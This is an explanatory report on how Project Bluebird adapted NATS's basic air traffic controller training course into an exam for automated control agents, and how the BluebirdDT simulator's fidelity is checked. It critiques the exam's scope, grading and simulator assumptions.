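# Evaluating automated air traffic control agents against human controller training standards

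## What controllers do and how trainees are examined

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moving in good order. Controllers watch the traffic on radar and give instructions by radio that pilots must follow. Aerodrome controllers work in the tower and handle the runway and the aircraft near it. Approach controllers handle arrivals and departures around an airport. Area controllers handle aircraft between departure and arrival, in what is called en route airspace. In the UK, a company called NATS holds the government contract for area control. It has almost 1,800 controllers across all three types, according to its recruitment page, *A career like no other*.

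Air traffic controllers need a licence to handle live traffic alone. Their training starts in a simulator, where instructors watch and grade them. Since January 2025, software has taken a version of the same exam. Project Bluebird, which NATS describes as a team of more than 40 experts from its own staff, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, develops agents, which are programs that choose and issue instructions to aircraft. The project adapted the first course that NATS gives its trainees into an exam for these agents, called Machine Basic Training. The exam's criteria, procedure and vocabulary come from human training, so understanding them requires some knowledge of a controller's job.

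### Two aircraft in one sector

En route airspace is divided into sectors, and one controller is responsible for each. A controller might have two aircraft on the radar display, BAW123 and AEU666. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses these callsigns in the diagrams that explain the technique NATS teaches.

Suppose AEU666 is cruising at flight level 330 (FL330). A flight level is a height in hundreds of feet, read off an altimeter that every crew has set to the same standard pressure, so FL330 is 33,000 feet. BAW123 is at FL290, on a track that crosses AEU666's. It has to climb because the controller has agreed with the next sector that BAW123 will arrive there at FL350. This agreement, called a coordination, fixes a level and a point of transfer, and the next sector's controller plans other traffic around it.

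Separation minima are the smallest distances allowed between aircraft. On the NATS course, they are 5 nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically. An aircraft may therefore pass directly above another with 1,000 feet between them, or fly at the same level 5 nautical miles away. A loss of separation occurs only when both distances are below their minima at the same time.

BAW123 must climb through the level of AEU666 to reach FL350. While BAW123 is between FL320 and FL340, the two aircraft are less than 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the controller needs them to stay 5 nautical miles apart laterally. At a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, BAW123 takes 80 seconds to get through that band, and at 480 knots it covers nearly 11 nautical miles in that time. The climb rate is only an estimate, since it varies with the type of aircraft, its weight and the weather. The pilot may also take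 a while to begin the climb.

The controller could clear BAW123 to FL320 and no higher for now. (A clearance is an instruction or permission given to an aircraft, such as a level, a heading or a speed.) The two aircraft would then be at least 1,000 feet apart when their tracks cross, however fast BAW123 climbs and even if the controller cannot get another message through. However, BAW123 would still be 3,000 feet below its coordinated level and would need a second climb later. The controller could instead turn AEU666 onto a heading that takes it behind BAW123, so that BAW123 can keep climbing. This lengthens AEU666's route, and the turn has to be early enough and large enough to keep the aircraft 5 miles apart.

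A third option is to let BAW123 climb straight through because it will probably be above FL340 in time, but trainees learn not to rely on an outcome that is only probable.

The controller issues clearances by voice, using the standard wording, or phraseology, in the radiotelephony manual of the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator. The pilot reads each clearance back, and the controller checks the readback. If BAW123 cannot reach FL350 by the agreed point, the controller has to call the next sector and settle on another level before the aircraft gets there. Near the boundary, the controller hands the flight over to the next sector's controller by telling the pilot to change to that sector's frequency. Real sectors hold many more than two aircraft, and each clearance given to one limits the clearances the controller can give the others.

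### The Area Basic course

NATS's five-month Area Basic course teaches air traffic control from scratch, and Carvell and colleagues report that every new trainee takes it. The classes cover law, weather, aircraft performance, controlling technique and radio discipline. Alongside them, trainees work through about 30 increasingly difficult simulator exercises with an instructor's guidance.

The exercises take place in a fictional sector called Medway, which NATS designed to resemble a range of en route airspace and to give trainees awkward problems. People called "pseudo-pilots" listen to the trainee's spoken instructions and fly the simulated aircraft accordingly, so a garbled clearance affects the exercise. Besides the radar display, the trainee has paper strips that carry the details of each flight. Trainees write their clearances on the strips and use them to look up what an aircraft can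 do and to spot conflicts, such as two flights due over the same point at the same level.

These practice exercises are formative, meaning the instructor grades them to follow the trainee's progress and give feedback. The exam consists of summative exercises that trainees have not seen before.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), which the UK kept with amendments after it left the EU, sets out where the course fits in the path to a licence. Initial training starts with basic training, which covers the fundamentals, followed by rating training, which prepares the trainee for one type of service, such as area control with radar. A trainee who completes both, is at least 18, holds a medical certificate and speaks adequate English can obtain a student licence, which allows them to control live traffic under an instructor's supervision. Unit training follows at an operational centre,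 includes at least one assessment on the real traffic there, and leads to the full licence. This licence carries a unit endorsement for a specific sector, group of sectors or working position, which the controller must renew at least every three years.

The Basic course is only the first stage of training. According to NATS, most trainees finish the college part in a year to eighteen months. Completing the Basic course does not entitle a trainee to control traffic, and the regulation requires the college to issue a certificate for it only if the trainee asks for one.

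### What instructors look for

Instructors grade each exercise under six headings, which NATS calls competencies. The definitions below follow Carvell and colleagues, and the examples apply them to BAW123 and AEU666.

| Competency | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping aircraft at least the minima apart, by a method that should keep them apart even if the controller gives no further instruction | BAW123 stops at FL320 until the two aircraft have passed |
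| Controlling | Instructing aircraft effectively: accurate headings, timely climbs and descents, allowance for what each aircraft can do, and no straying outside the sector | The turn takes AEU666 behind BAW123 at the first attempt |
| Planning | Foreseeing how aircraft will interact and having a plan for the whole sector | The trainee notices the crossing as soon as BAW123 enters the sector |
| Coordination | Making agreements with neighbouring sectors in good time, and keeping them | BAW123 leaves at FL350, or the next sector has already accepted another level |
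| Communication | Delivering correct phraseology with confidence, answering pilots' requests and managing the frequency, for instance by combining instructions | The trainee gives BAW123 its new level in the standard wording |
| Human Factors | Attitude to training, resilience after mistakes, and other personal qualities that fit nowhere else | After a late turn, the trainee recovers and attends to the rest of the traffic |

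The headings overlap. If the trainee turns AEU666 too late, the instructor may see poor technique (Controlling), a conflict that the trainee failed to foresee (Planning), a moment when nothing guaranteed that the aircraft would stay apart (Safety), or quite possibly all three. Human Factors differs from the other headings because it concerns the trainee more than the traffic.

Safety requires more than meeting the separation minima. A trainee can complete an exercise without a loss of separation and still do badly, because the instructor also assesses whether separation depended on luck. Controllers speak of *ensuring* separation. The clearance to FL320 ensures it, but climbing through FL330 and hoping the aircraft stay apart does not, even if they end up 10 miles apart.

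The exam has a theoretical and a practical part. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* sets a pass mark of 75% for the theory but no numerical mark for the practical assessment, which takes place on a simulator or a part-task trainer (a device that reproduces only some of the job). Assessors pass a trainee who "consistently demonstrates the required performance" and whose behaviour is fit for safe operations, so they have to judge what counts as consistent.

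The CAA's licensing and training handbook, *Air Traffic Controllers* (CAP 2331, 2024), sets out how trainees are assessed. An assessor or a simulator instructor writes a separate report on each summative exercise. Assessors hold a special endorsement for the task, while instructors must have been trained by the college to write these reports and have written at least two under supervision. The assessor for the course then collates the reports and decides whether the result is satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Trainees may sit a written or oral examination twice, but they fail the course if their practical result is unsatisfactory.

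The CAA must also approve the assessment method. A college must set out the performance objectives, the assessment conditions, the scripted density and complexity of the traffic, the report form and, if it uses one, the grading scale. NATS grades each competency on a four-grade scale. The CAA wants the traffic scripted so that the exam is repeatable and fair from one trainee to the next. These qualities also make the exam attractive for comparing two pieces of software.

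### From the regulation to the college's list

The regulation does not sort its requirements for the basic assessment under the six competencies. What *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* has instead is thirteen performance objectives, all of them short. The trainee must

- check and use the equipment of the working position;
- keep a mental picture of the traffic by monitoring and identifying aircraft;
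- monitor and update the flight data display;
- keep a continuous listening watch on the frequency;
- issue appropriate clearances, instructions and information;
- use approved phraseology;
- communicate effectively;
- apply separation;
- coordinate as necessary;
- follow the procedures of the simulated airspace;
- detect potential conflicts;
- appreciate which actions come first;
- choose appropriate methods of separation.

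Most of these fit easily under one of the NATS headings. Human Factors has no counterpart among the thirteen, and the closest match is the separate requirement that behaviour be fit for safe operations. Three of the objectives (the listening watch, phraseology and effective communication) concern the radio.

The next document down is the CAA's *Air Traffic Controllers* (2020), CAP 794, on the objectives of initial training. In the foreword, the CAA says its purpose is to supply UK-specific content that colleges must teach in addition to what the regulation requires. For basic training in area control, this content includes the British wake turbulence categories, the special arrangements for royal flights, and the order of priority for police and medical helicopters. Carvell and colleagues describe CAP 794 more broadly, as a text that organises the regulation's objectives by type of control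 and adds detail. That description fits its layout, which has a chapter for each type.

Some of the national differences concern central parts of the job. One, in the part for the later rating course, governs when an aircraft may climb to a level that another has just left. Under the international text, an aircraft has vacated a level once it is more than 300 feet away from it. British controllers wait until they see that the aircraft is 400 feet or more from the level and still moving away, or until the pilot reports leaving it. Exam criteria written from CAP 794 alone would cover the national differences but miss the main requirements, which are in the regulation and the official guidance on how to comply with it.

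The last document in the chain is the Verification and Cross Reference Index, which is internal to NATS. It maps the course against the regulation's objectives and assigns each objective a teaching method and an assessment method. The CAA expects something of the kind, since under CAP 2331 a college should be able to show that it assesses or examines every objective at some point. Written and oral examinations cover subjects such as aviation law. An instructor can measure the remaining 39 objectives by watching someone control traffic. These include "Identify separation problems" and "Appreciate relative velocity between aircraft". Outsiders can read the regulation and both CAA publications, but they can't check how NATS got from those public rules to the 39 objectives because the index is internal.

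Even the 39 are terse, so the Bluebird researchers also used a manual on competency-based training and assessment of controllers from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Its performance criteria describe behaviours that count as evidence of each competency. For example, the regulation lists "applying separation" without further detail. The list that Carvell and colleagues drew mainly from the manual breaks this down into whether the controller selects the most appropriate method, whether the clearances keep the aircraft apart, and whether the controller then monitors the action and adjusts it if it is not working. An instructor can judge most of these from the display and the record of clearances, and two instructors who disagree can at least find out where they disagree.

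SKYbrary's *Regulation 2025/2143 amending Regulation 2015/340 as regards ATCO CBTA and virtual training* (2025), an article on an aviation safety reference site, lists the principles for assessing competency that the EU has now written into law. Assessors must judge the same performance consistently against the same model. They must observe a competency several times and in several contexts. A person counts as competent only after showing all the competencies together, so excellent radio work cannot make up for weak separation.

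From January 2029, the EU will replace the thirteen objectives for basic training with seven competencies. That amendment does not bind the UK, whose version of the regulation still has the thirteen objectives. British rules may also change soon. The CAA's *Call for Information on Future Air Traffic Services Rulemaking* (2026) began work that the regulator expects to bring widespread changes to the structure and format of the rules for air traffic services. Anyone who reports that an agent met "the regulatory standard" should therefore state which edition of the regulation they used.

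### Why researchers took up the syllabus

Researchers have tried to automate controllers' decisions for more than fifty years, first with hand-written rules and more recently with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in simulation. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in service yet made these decisions. Tools in service predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, and controllers decide how to resolve them. The closest to doing so was ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that relies on hand-written rules and was not yet in operation.

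Carvell and colleagues attribute much of this to the problems that academics set themselves. They argue that researchers simplify the task to suit their method until it is no longer air traffic control. The Basic course offered a middle ground between toy problems and real sectors. It is much simpler than operational control, but the people who simplified it were teaching the job and kept what they thought was essential for a beginner.

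Unrealistic research does not fully explain fifty years without a product. The consequences of an error and the difficulty of certifying software would keep automation out of control rooms however realistic the research was, and the paper does not analyse a published benchmark to show where it misleads. The complaint is easier to accept as a criticism of scoring. A simulation that only counts losses of separation would give full marks for letting BAW123 climb through FL330 if separation happened to be maintained, but a NATS instructor would record a failure to ensure separation.

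## Choosing which training criteria an agent can be held to

Testing an automated air traffic control agent requires criteria that a simulator run can show it meeting or missing, and a tester has only a few runs. Controller training syllabuses are arranged for teaching, so some of their objectives do not suit such a test. EASA's *AMC1 ATCO.D.010(a) Composition of initial training* (2023), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, divides basic training into subjects, topics and subtopics, with one or more objectives under each subtopic. Some of these objectives concern what a student knows or understands, which a teacher has months to assess.

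Carvell and colleagues spent a year turning the Basic course into such a list for Machine Basic Training (MBT). They started from the 39 practically assessed objectives and the finer criteria in the ICAO manual, then worked with operational controllers and college instructors to mark each criterion as in or out of scope, which took 15 workshops. They aimed to keep the scope as broad as possible, dropping only criteria that made agents harder to engineer and were not part of the core task of controlling traffic and keeping aircraft apart.

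That test covers how much work a criterion requires from the developers and how central it is to the job, but not whether dropping it makes the rest of the exam easier. Project Bluebird also builds agents, so the people designing the exam had an interest in which criteria were kept. The controllers and instructors were a check on that interest, though Carvell and colleagues do not report how many took part or where they disagreed.

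Colleges tailor criteria for human courses too. ICAO's *Manual on Air Traffic Controller Competency-based Training and Assessment* (2016) offers a generic set of competencies and observable behaviours, from which each organisation builds its own "adapted competency model". A unit without radar, for instance, can drop or reword a criterion about reading radar data. Removing a whole competency is more serious, and ICAO asks for a clear and justifiable reason. An assessment is valid only if it covers everything in the adapted model and nothing outside it. MBT's list is in effect an adapted model for software, so it is fair to judge it by these rules. (Carvell and colleagues cite the first edition of the manual. ICAO's *Manual on Air Traffic Controller Competency-Based Training and Assessment* (2022) is the second, so anyone reusing the criteria should check the wording.)

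### The scope table

The published list has 64 criteria, each with an identifier.

| Competency | In scope | Partial | Out of scope | Example in scope | Example partial or out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 | 0 | 1 | MBT.SAFETY.001: always maintains safe separation | MBT.SAFETY.008: tells pilots about nearby traffic |
| Controlling | 19 | 1 | 6 | MBT.CONTROL.009: allows for aircraft performance | MBT.CONTROL.020 (partial): allows for wind |
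| Planning | 10 | 0 | 2 | MBT.PLAN.004: identifies traffic conflicts | MBT.PLAN.011: keeps the flight strips up to date |
| Coordination | 2 | 2 | 4 | MBT.COORD.001: aircraft leave the sector as agreed | MBT.COORD.004 (partial): arranges transfers by the prescribed procedures |
| Communication | 1 | 0 | 9 | MBT.COMMS.001: transfers communication in good time | MBT.COMMS.002: uses standard phraseology |
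| Human Factors | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| Total | 39 | 3 | 22 | | |

The 39 criteria in scope differ from the college's 39 objectives, and the matching totals are a coincidence. The objectives span all six competencies, while the criteria in scope include none for Human Factors and only one for Communication. Carvell and colleagues do not show which objective each criterion came from, so an outsider cannot check that the table covers every objective.

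Carvell and colleagues describe Communication as out of scope, yet they include the criterion MBT.COMMS.001. Their published grades have no Communication heading, so instructors need guidance on where to count a late handover. Coordination seems the natural heading, since the delay keeps the next sector waiting.

The number of criteria under a heading does not show how much the heading matters. Instructors grade each competency as a whole, and Safety, with seven criteria, is no less important than Controlling, with 19. Separation appears under three headings, in MBT.SAFETY.001, MBT.PLAN.008 (applies appropriate separation) and MBT.CONTROL.012 (issues clearances that ensure separation), so one careless climb clearance could lower three grades. ICAO's example model has a single competency for separation and conflict resolution.

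Some criteria in scope are hard to observe in a software agent. MBT.CONTROL.001 to 003 cover monitoring the traffic, acquiring information and combining it into an overall picture. In ICAO's sample guide for assessors, a trainee gives evidence of this by opening menus and expanding radar labels to find out more about a flight. An agent receives the same information as data, without opening menus, so the instructor can only infer from its clearances that it used the data. Those clearances already count towards other criteria.

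The MBT wording also differs from ICAO's. ICAO's examples of hazardous situations include terrain, bad weather and more traffic than the sector can handle, but MBT.PLAN.003 keeps only separation from other aircraft and navigational deviations. ICAO says its examples are explanatory and that course designers may leave them out, but a developer who reads only the MBT version will have a narrower idea of which situations an agent should recognize as hazardous.

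### Why criteria were left out

Only six of the 22 excluded criteria have a note explaining the exclusion. For the other 16, readers have to infer the reason from BluebirdDT, Project Bluebird's simulated replica of UK en route airspace.

Some criteria do not apply because of how the simulator works. BluebirdDT has a basic strip board that updates itself, so the criteria on keeping strips up to date and showing conflicts on them (MBT.PLAN.011 and 012) are excluded. It also shows every aircraft as if it had a transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's identity and height to radar, so the criterion on handling aircraft without one (MBT.CONTROL.026) is excluded too. The criteria on verifying an aircraft's identity and reported height (MBT.CONTROL.021 and 025) have no note, but an agent that receives both as data has little to verify.

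Coordination is partly excluded because Project Bluebird fixed the agreements between sectors in advance, so MBT.COORD.004 is marked partial. If BAW123 had to exit at FL350, for example, the exam's designers would enter that level before the run, and the instructor would check only whether the agent achieved it. Fixing the agreements was a choice, since *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that BluebirdDT also allows sectors to negotiate and change them.

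Fixing the agreements helps the agent in one way and hinders it in another. A trainee who wants to hand over AEU666 on a heading may first have to agree this with the next sector, whereas MBT assumes that agreement (MBT.COORD.005). But a trainee can also resolve a conflict by asking the next sector to take BAW123 at FL320. The agent cannot, so MBT.COORD.007, which covers resolving conflicts this way, is excluded. MBT.COORD.002 is a less clear case. It requires the agent to revise an agreement in good time if an aircraft cannot meet it, but the Basic exercises are meant to have achievable levels throughout, so an instructor would probably see this criterion tested only after the agent had made a mistake.

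Most of the Communication criteria are excluded because the interface has no speech. Pepper and colleagues list eleven instructions that a controller or agent can give in BluebirdDT. Ten change an aircraft's route, heading, level, speed or rate of climb, and the other tells it to contact another frequency. The agent sends them as text with a fixed syntax, so it cannot speak unclearly or choose the wrong phrase. It also cannot pass on information without giving an instruction, which probably explains why MBT.SAFETY.008 on nearby traffic and MBT.COMMS.005 on routing information are excluded.

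A few exclusions are harder to explain. MBT.CONTROL.023 concerns the levels that eastbound and westbound aircraft should use, and MBT.CONTROL.024 concerns when one aircraft may move to a level that another is leaving. An agent that can issue climbs and descents can get both wrong. MBT.COMMS.004, on transferring aircraft to the appropriate frequency, is also excluded, even though BluebirdDT lets the agent specify one. As the list stands, MBT checks whether a handover is on time but not whether the aircraft is sent to the right frequency.

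MBT.CONTROL.020 is partial because the people running the exam can switch the wind off if the agent cannot handle it. Turning AEU666 behind BAW123 is easier in still air, so two agents examined with different wind settings have not taken the same exam. ICAO allows easier conditions during training, but it calls the result an interim competency standard and expects the course designer to define it. An MBT report should likewise state the wind setting next to the grades.

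The gaps are larger when measured against the thirteen objectives in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340*. MBT excludes approved phraseology and almost everything else that would count as effective communication. It has no criterion for the listening watch, and updating the flight data display was dropped along with the strips. An agent that passes MBT has therefore not met the standard of the assessment that the regulation describes.

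### Two accounts of what MBT measures

In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) present Mallard, an agent that simulates its plans before issuing clearances and is designed for airspace where aircraft follow predefined GPS-guided routes. They describe MBT as assessing an agent on Safety, Planning, Coordination and Interpretability, whereas Carvell and colleagues grade Safety, Controlling, Planning and Coordination.

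Kent and colleagues define Interpretability as logical coherence and alignment with standard phraseology, though MBT.COMMS.002 puts phraseology out of scope. Later in the paper, they describe Interpretability as the operational clarity of the agent's solutions, without mentioning phraseology.

Carvell and colleagues' four headings are the better guide for anyone running the exam, because assessors used them in 2025. Kent and colleagues had tried Mallard on only a small subset of the scenarios and were describing an evaluation they had not yet carried out. Carvell, De Ath and Everson co-wrote both papers, so a dispute about the exam is unlikely. Mallard's designers wanted its reasoning to be easy to follow, and that aim may have influenced how they described the exam.

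Without Controlling, MBT would lose 19 of its 39 criteria in scope. A grade for phraseology would reveal little about Mallard, because it picks commands such as "Climb FL330" from a fixed set that its programmers wrote in standard wording. It is more useful to assess whether a controller could put the agent's solution into ordinary clearances. Kent and colleagues object that optimisation methods often produce flight paths that look erratic and are hard to convey by voice, and an instructor can already mark an agent down for that under Controlling.

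### Deciding on a criterion

Three questions help in deciding whether to hold an agent to a criterion:

1. Is it observable? An instructor who watches the run or reads its log should be able to tell whether the agent met it.
2. Can the agent affect it? If the simulator does the work or fixes the outcome, a good result is no credit to the agent.
3. Does leaving it out make another criterion easier to meet, or harder to judge?

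The designer should keep any criterion that is observable and within the agent's control. Before dropping any other criterion, the designer should answer the third question and, if the answer is yes, change the simulator or find other evidence.

MBT.PLAN.012 covers showing conflicts in the strip display. An instructor can see a trainee do this, but an agent can't be graded on it because BluebirdDT updates the strips without the agent. Leaving the criterion out hardly makes the agent's task easier, since software loses no time to writing, but it does deprive the instructor of evidence. A trainee's strips are evidence that the trainee has spotted a conflict, which MBT.PLAN.004 requires. Without them, an agent that turns AEU666 in good time might have foreseen the crossing or acted for some other reason. ICAO describes the same difficulty with human trainees. An instructor can't directly see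 whether a trainee put arrivals in order through planning or by chance, and has to watch it happen repeatedly.

The criterion can be dropped if there is other evidence that the agent plans well. BluebirdDT can display an agent's planned manoeuvres when the agent provides them, and an instructor can compare the plan with the clearances it then issues. An agent that provides no plan needs to be tested on more runs before anyone can conclude that it plans well.

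MBT.COMMS.003 requires a controller to order transmissions by priority, because only one person can speak on a frequency at a time. The log records the order and timing of instructions, so the criterion is observable. However, BluebirdDT permits simultaneous transmissions, so the agent never has to choose which to send first.

An agent that can instruct several aircraft at the same moment will find it easier to meet MBT.PLAN.009 (order of priorities) and MBT.PLAN.010 (timely clearances), and perhaps Safety too. Suppose BAW123 and AEU666 both need to turn, and each instruction and readback takes ten seconds. At 480 knots, the second aircraft flies another 1.3 nautical miles before its instruction begins. If six aircraft need instructions at once, the last waits 50 seconds and flies 6.7 miles, which is more than the lateral separation minimum. A trainee, who has to instruct them one at a time,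 must foresee this delay and start early, or decide which aircraft can wait.

MBT.COMMS.003 should therefore be in scope, contrary to the published table. Testing it doesn't require speech, only a simulator that holds each instruction until the previous exchange is over. The simulated pilot's reaction delay doesn't do this, because it applies to each aircraft separately. If the simulator cannot queue instructions, the examiners could at least count the overlapping ones and report the number beside the Planning grade.

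### What could replace Human Factors

Carvell and colleagues leave Human Factors to future work, which they call critical. The regulation also requires human factors in unit training and in refresher training for qualified controllers, so an agent that progressed to those stages would encounter the subject again.

Attitude to feedback is a useful criterion for assessing people. NATS's *Innovation outside the ops room* (2026) describes a selection test in which applicants attempt a task in several short runs. Assessors give feedback between runs and watch how the applicants respond, because NATS wants to know how well they will learn as well as how they perform now. An agent built from fixed rules has no attitude to feedback. Its developers read the instructor's report and change the code. The closest equivalent is to assess whether their correction fixed the fault and whether it broke something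 the previous version did well. This requires a record of versions and repeated exercises, and the result is an assessment of the development team.

Other parts of Human Factors apply better to agents. Two of ICAO's personal criteria are already in MBT under Controlling: detecting and resolving one's own errors (MBT.CONTROL.006) and maintaining focus as traffic levels vary (MBT.CONTROL.018). Software can do worse in heavy traffic even though it does not get tired or flustered. Mallard resolves predicted conflicts one after another and, in the version that Kent and colleagues describe, tries at most three successive fixes in any one plan. If conflicts remain, it discards the latest fix and tries another. It would therefore fail in a busy sector that needed four fixes, even if each was simple. The limit is adjustable, but examiners would find such a weakness only by running an agent at several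 traffic levels.

For agents, the criterion of resilience after a mistake could be adapted to test recovery from a disturbance. The simulated pilots in BluebirdDT can be set to misinterpret a clearance, so an examiner could have an aircraft climb to the wrong level and see whether the agent notices, how long it takes, and whether it neglects the rest of the sector meanwhile. Because the examiner causes the error, every agent can face the same one, whereas instructors usually have to wait for a trainee to make a mistake.

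Asking for help may be the most useful counterpart. ICAO's example model expects controllers to recognise when they need support and ask for it. Similarly, when Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure in their tests, which is reasonable if the question is whether Mallard can handle the traffic. But if an alert is penalised as much as any other failure, developers have a reason to reduce even justified alerts. Examiners could record the failure to find a plan under Planning and grade the alert separately, on whether the agent needed help and whether it asked early enough for a controller to take over.

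## Building the exam: simulator, exercises and fidelity checks

Testing an agent against the criteria requires a simulator to fly the aircraft, an interface through which the agent sees the traffic and issues clearances, practice exercises for the developers, a separate set of exercises withheld for the exam, and a display on which instructors can watch the agent. BluebirdDT provides all of these. Pepper and colleagues argue that no earlier simulator combined realistic variation in aircraft performance with operational data and interfaces for both agents and human assessors.

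The exam uses only part of BluebirdDT, which mostly represents the real sectors of the London Area Control Centre. For MBT, Project Bluebird added the fictional Medway sector, the college's exercises and a copy of the program that moves the aircraft in the college's simulator.

### What the agent sees and does

BluebirdDT advances in steps, typically of six seconds, which is about how often a controller's radar picture updates. At each step, the agent can submit instructions and gets back the full state of the simulation, according to *The bluebird_dt digital twin*, Project Bluebird's web page for the simulator's software package. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) write in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the agent needs only to connect over a web interface and write its clearances in a fixed format. Any program that can do this can take the exam, whatever method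 it uses to make decisions.

Besides transferring an aircraft to another frequency, the agent can send it direct to a waypoint, give it a heading, turn it left or right by a number of degrees, or tell it to keep its present heading. It can order an immediate climb or descent, or a descent that must reach a level by a given waypoint, starting either at once or when the pilot chooses. Separate instructions set the airspeed, the Mach number, and the rate of climb or descent. These are enough for the solutions described earlier for BAW123 and AEU666, since stopping a climb at FL320 and turning an aircraft each take one instruction.

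Real controllers can use holding patterns and conditional clearances, such as an instruction to fly at a given speed from 12 miles before a waypoint, but Keane and colleagues note that BluebirdDT does not yet support either. It also treats an instruction to fly at a given speed or faster as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

Such gaps can affect the grading. In January 2025, an assessor criticised one agent for not "orbiting" an aircraft, which means flying it in a circle so it has time to lose height. BluebirdDT has no orbit instruction, so the agent would have had to combine several turns. Instructors should have the list of available instructions when they grade, so they can tell whether an agent made a poor decision or lacked the option.

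BluebirdDT replaces the course's pseudo-pilots with a simple program that receives each clearance and makes the aircraft follow it after a delay that the examiner can set. Every agent therefore works with the same simulated pilot, whereas trainees can have different pseudo-pilots.

The examiner also has to decide what to hide from the agent. BluebirdDT supplies a wind forecast but hides the wind that moves the aircraft, because controllers only have forecasts. The simulator also has a trajectory predictor, which calculates where each aircraft goes next. The college's exercises contain no random variation in how aircraft perform, so an agent that could consult this predictor would know exactly when BAW123 would climb through FL340, which a trainee has to estimate. Exam reports should state which predictor the agent used.

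### What the instructor sees

The instructor has a radar display, digital flight strips and a panel for issuing instructions, all modelled on the equipment in live operations. The instructor connects to the same running simulation as the agent and can watch the run live, take over individual aircraft or replay the run later. Taking over an aircraft is useful in a practice session, but in an exam it would change the traffic the agent has to handle, so the examiner should forbid it or record it.

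If an agent supplies its plan, the display shows the planned tracks as lines and the planned clearances as points along them. It can also circle the aircraft that influenced a decision. Keane and colleagues advise against showing more than a controller can absorb in real time, such as every branch of a decision tree.

How much of a plan the instructor can see depends on the agent. Some rules-based agents plan only the next interaction and instruction, while an agent that searches through possible futures may plan an aircraft's whole flight through the sector. The instructor will have more evidence of planning from the second agent, even if both issue equally good clearances. The circles around relevant aircraft also need checking. Keane and colleagues point out that what counts as relevant varies between agents, and they suggest asking controllers whether they would have picked the same aircraft.

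### How a small error changes an exercise

The college's training specialists write each exercise by hand and place the aircraft so that particular conflicts will arise. Suppose BAW123 and AEU666 are both at FL330, flying at 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles. AEU666 will reach the crossing point when BAW123 is still 5 nautical miles short of it. If nobody intervenes, they will pass about 3.5 nautical miles apart, which is a loss of separation.

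Suppose AEU666 flies 10 knots too fast in the copy of this exercise. After 15 minutes, it is 2.5 miles further along than the writers intended, and the aircraft pass more than 5 miles apart. The conflict has disappeared, so an agent that does nothing gets credit for solving it. The same error could also create an unintended conflict between another pair of aircraft, perhaps when the agent is already busy.

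### The replay test

Project Bluebird looks for these errors by replaying trainees' exercises. The college's simulator logs each clearance a trainee issues and the path each aircraft flies. The researchers set up the same exercise in BluebirdDT, reissue the clearances at the same moments, and measure each aircraft's distance from its logged position at every six-second update. Because the clearances are identical, any difference comes from the simulation.

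College instructors suggested accepting errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles laterally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically, both half of the separation minima. They thought smaller errors were unlikely to alter the conflicts in an exercise.

Carvell and colleagues applied the test to the three summative exercises the agents sat, using 46 trainee simulations logged between November 2024 and June 2025. They excluded unfinished simulations, background aircraft that never entered Medway, and aircraft given clearances that BluebirdDT and the agents do not use.

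| Summative exercise | Simulations | Mean vertical error, feet (standard deviation) | Mean horizontal error, nautical miles (standard deviation) | Aircraft within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10 (4) | 0.25 (0.04) | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 32 (22) | 0.26 (0.03) | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 37 (11) | 0.17 (0.02) | 92.1% |

The average errors are small, at about a tenth of the lateral limit or less and under 40 feet vertically. But the third exercise has both the smallest average horizontal error and the most aircraft outside the limits, so a low average can hide a few aircraft with large errors. Carvell and colleagues checked these outliers by hand to confirm that none of them removed an intended conflict or caused a new one, but they do not report how many aircraft this involved or whether instructors did the checking. It would be better to report both, because whoever does the checking needs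 to know what each exercise is meant to test.

Pepper and colleagues had 32 trainee runs of each of the 31 formative exercises. For each exercise, they averaged the error across all aircraft, updates and runs, and every average was well below both limits. This is limited evidence because the instructors' limits apply to individual aircraft. In an exercise with 20 aircraft, one could be 20 miles out of place and the rest only 0.2 miles, and the average would still be just 1.2 miles. This weakness matters less for the formative exercises because they do not decide whether an agent passes.

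The limits are generous. In the example above, AEU666 was only 2.5 miles out of place, yet the conflict disappeared. If two aircraft have errors in opposite directions, the distance between them can change by as much as 5 miles. A more direct test would take each pair of aircraft that the writers meant to conflict and compare how close they come in the two simulators.

The replayed clearances also came from trainees, and an agent may combine instructions in ways no trainee would, such as a series of small turns. The replay test does not show how faithfully BluebirdDT handles those combinations. The examiners could check this by reissuing an agent's logged clearances in the college's simulator and comparing the results.

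Anyone repeating the exercise should complete the full fidelity check before testing any agents. The first agents took the exam in January 2025, five months before the last of the replay data arrived, so the full check cannot have preceded that round. An instructor should also confirm that the planned conflicts still occur with the wind off, because the replays used the wind that the trainees had, whereas examiners may switch it off. A 30-knot tailwind carries an aircraft 7.5 miles in 15 minutes, three times the lateral limit, so turning the wind off could disturb the conflicts far more than any fault in the predictor.

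### The assurance case for the simulator

The replay test is one piece of evidence in an assurance case that Keane and colleagues are writing for BluebirdDT. An assurance case is a document, long used in safety engineering, that breaks a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The main claim here is that BluebirdDT "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", which are training and testing agents.

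Eleven smaller claims support it, in four groups. They cover the data that feeds BluebirdDT, how well BluebirdDT represents and replays that data, the trajectory predictors, and the link to the agents, including whether messages arrive complete and on time.

The replay test belongs to the third group. NATS let the researchers see the code for ACE, the college's predictor, so they could translate it into BluebirdDT and compare the two versions on known cases. Any differences should come only from the translation or from numerical approximation. The test therefore shows that BluebirdDT behaves like the college's simulator. The separate claim that it behaves like real aircraft rests on a different, probabilistic predictor.

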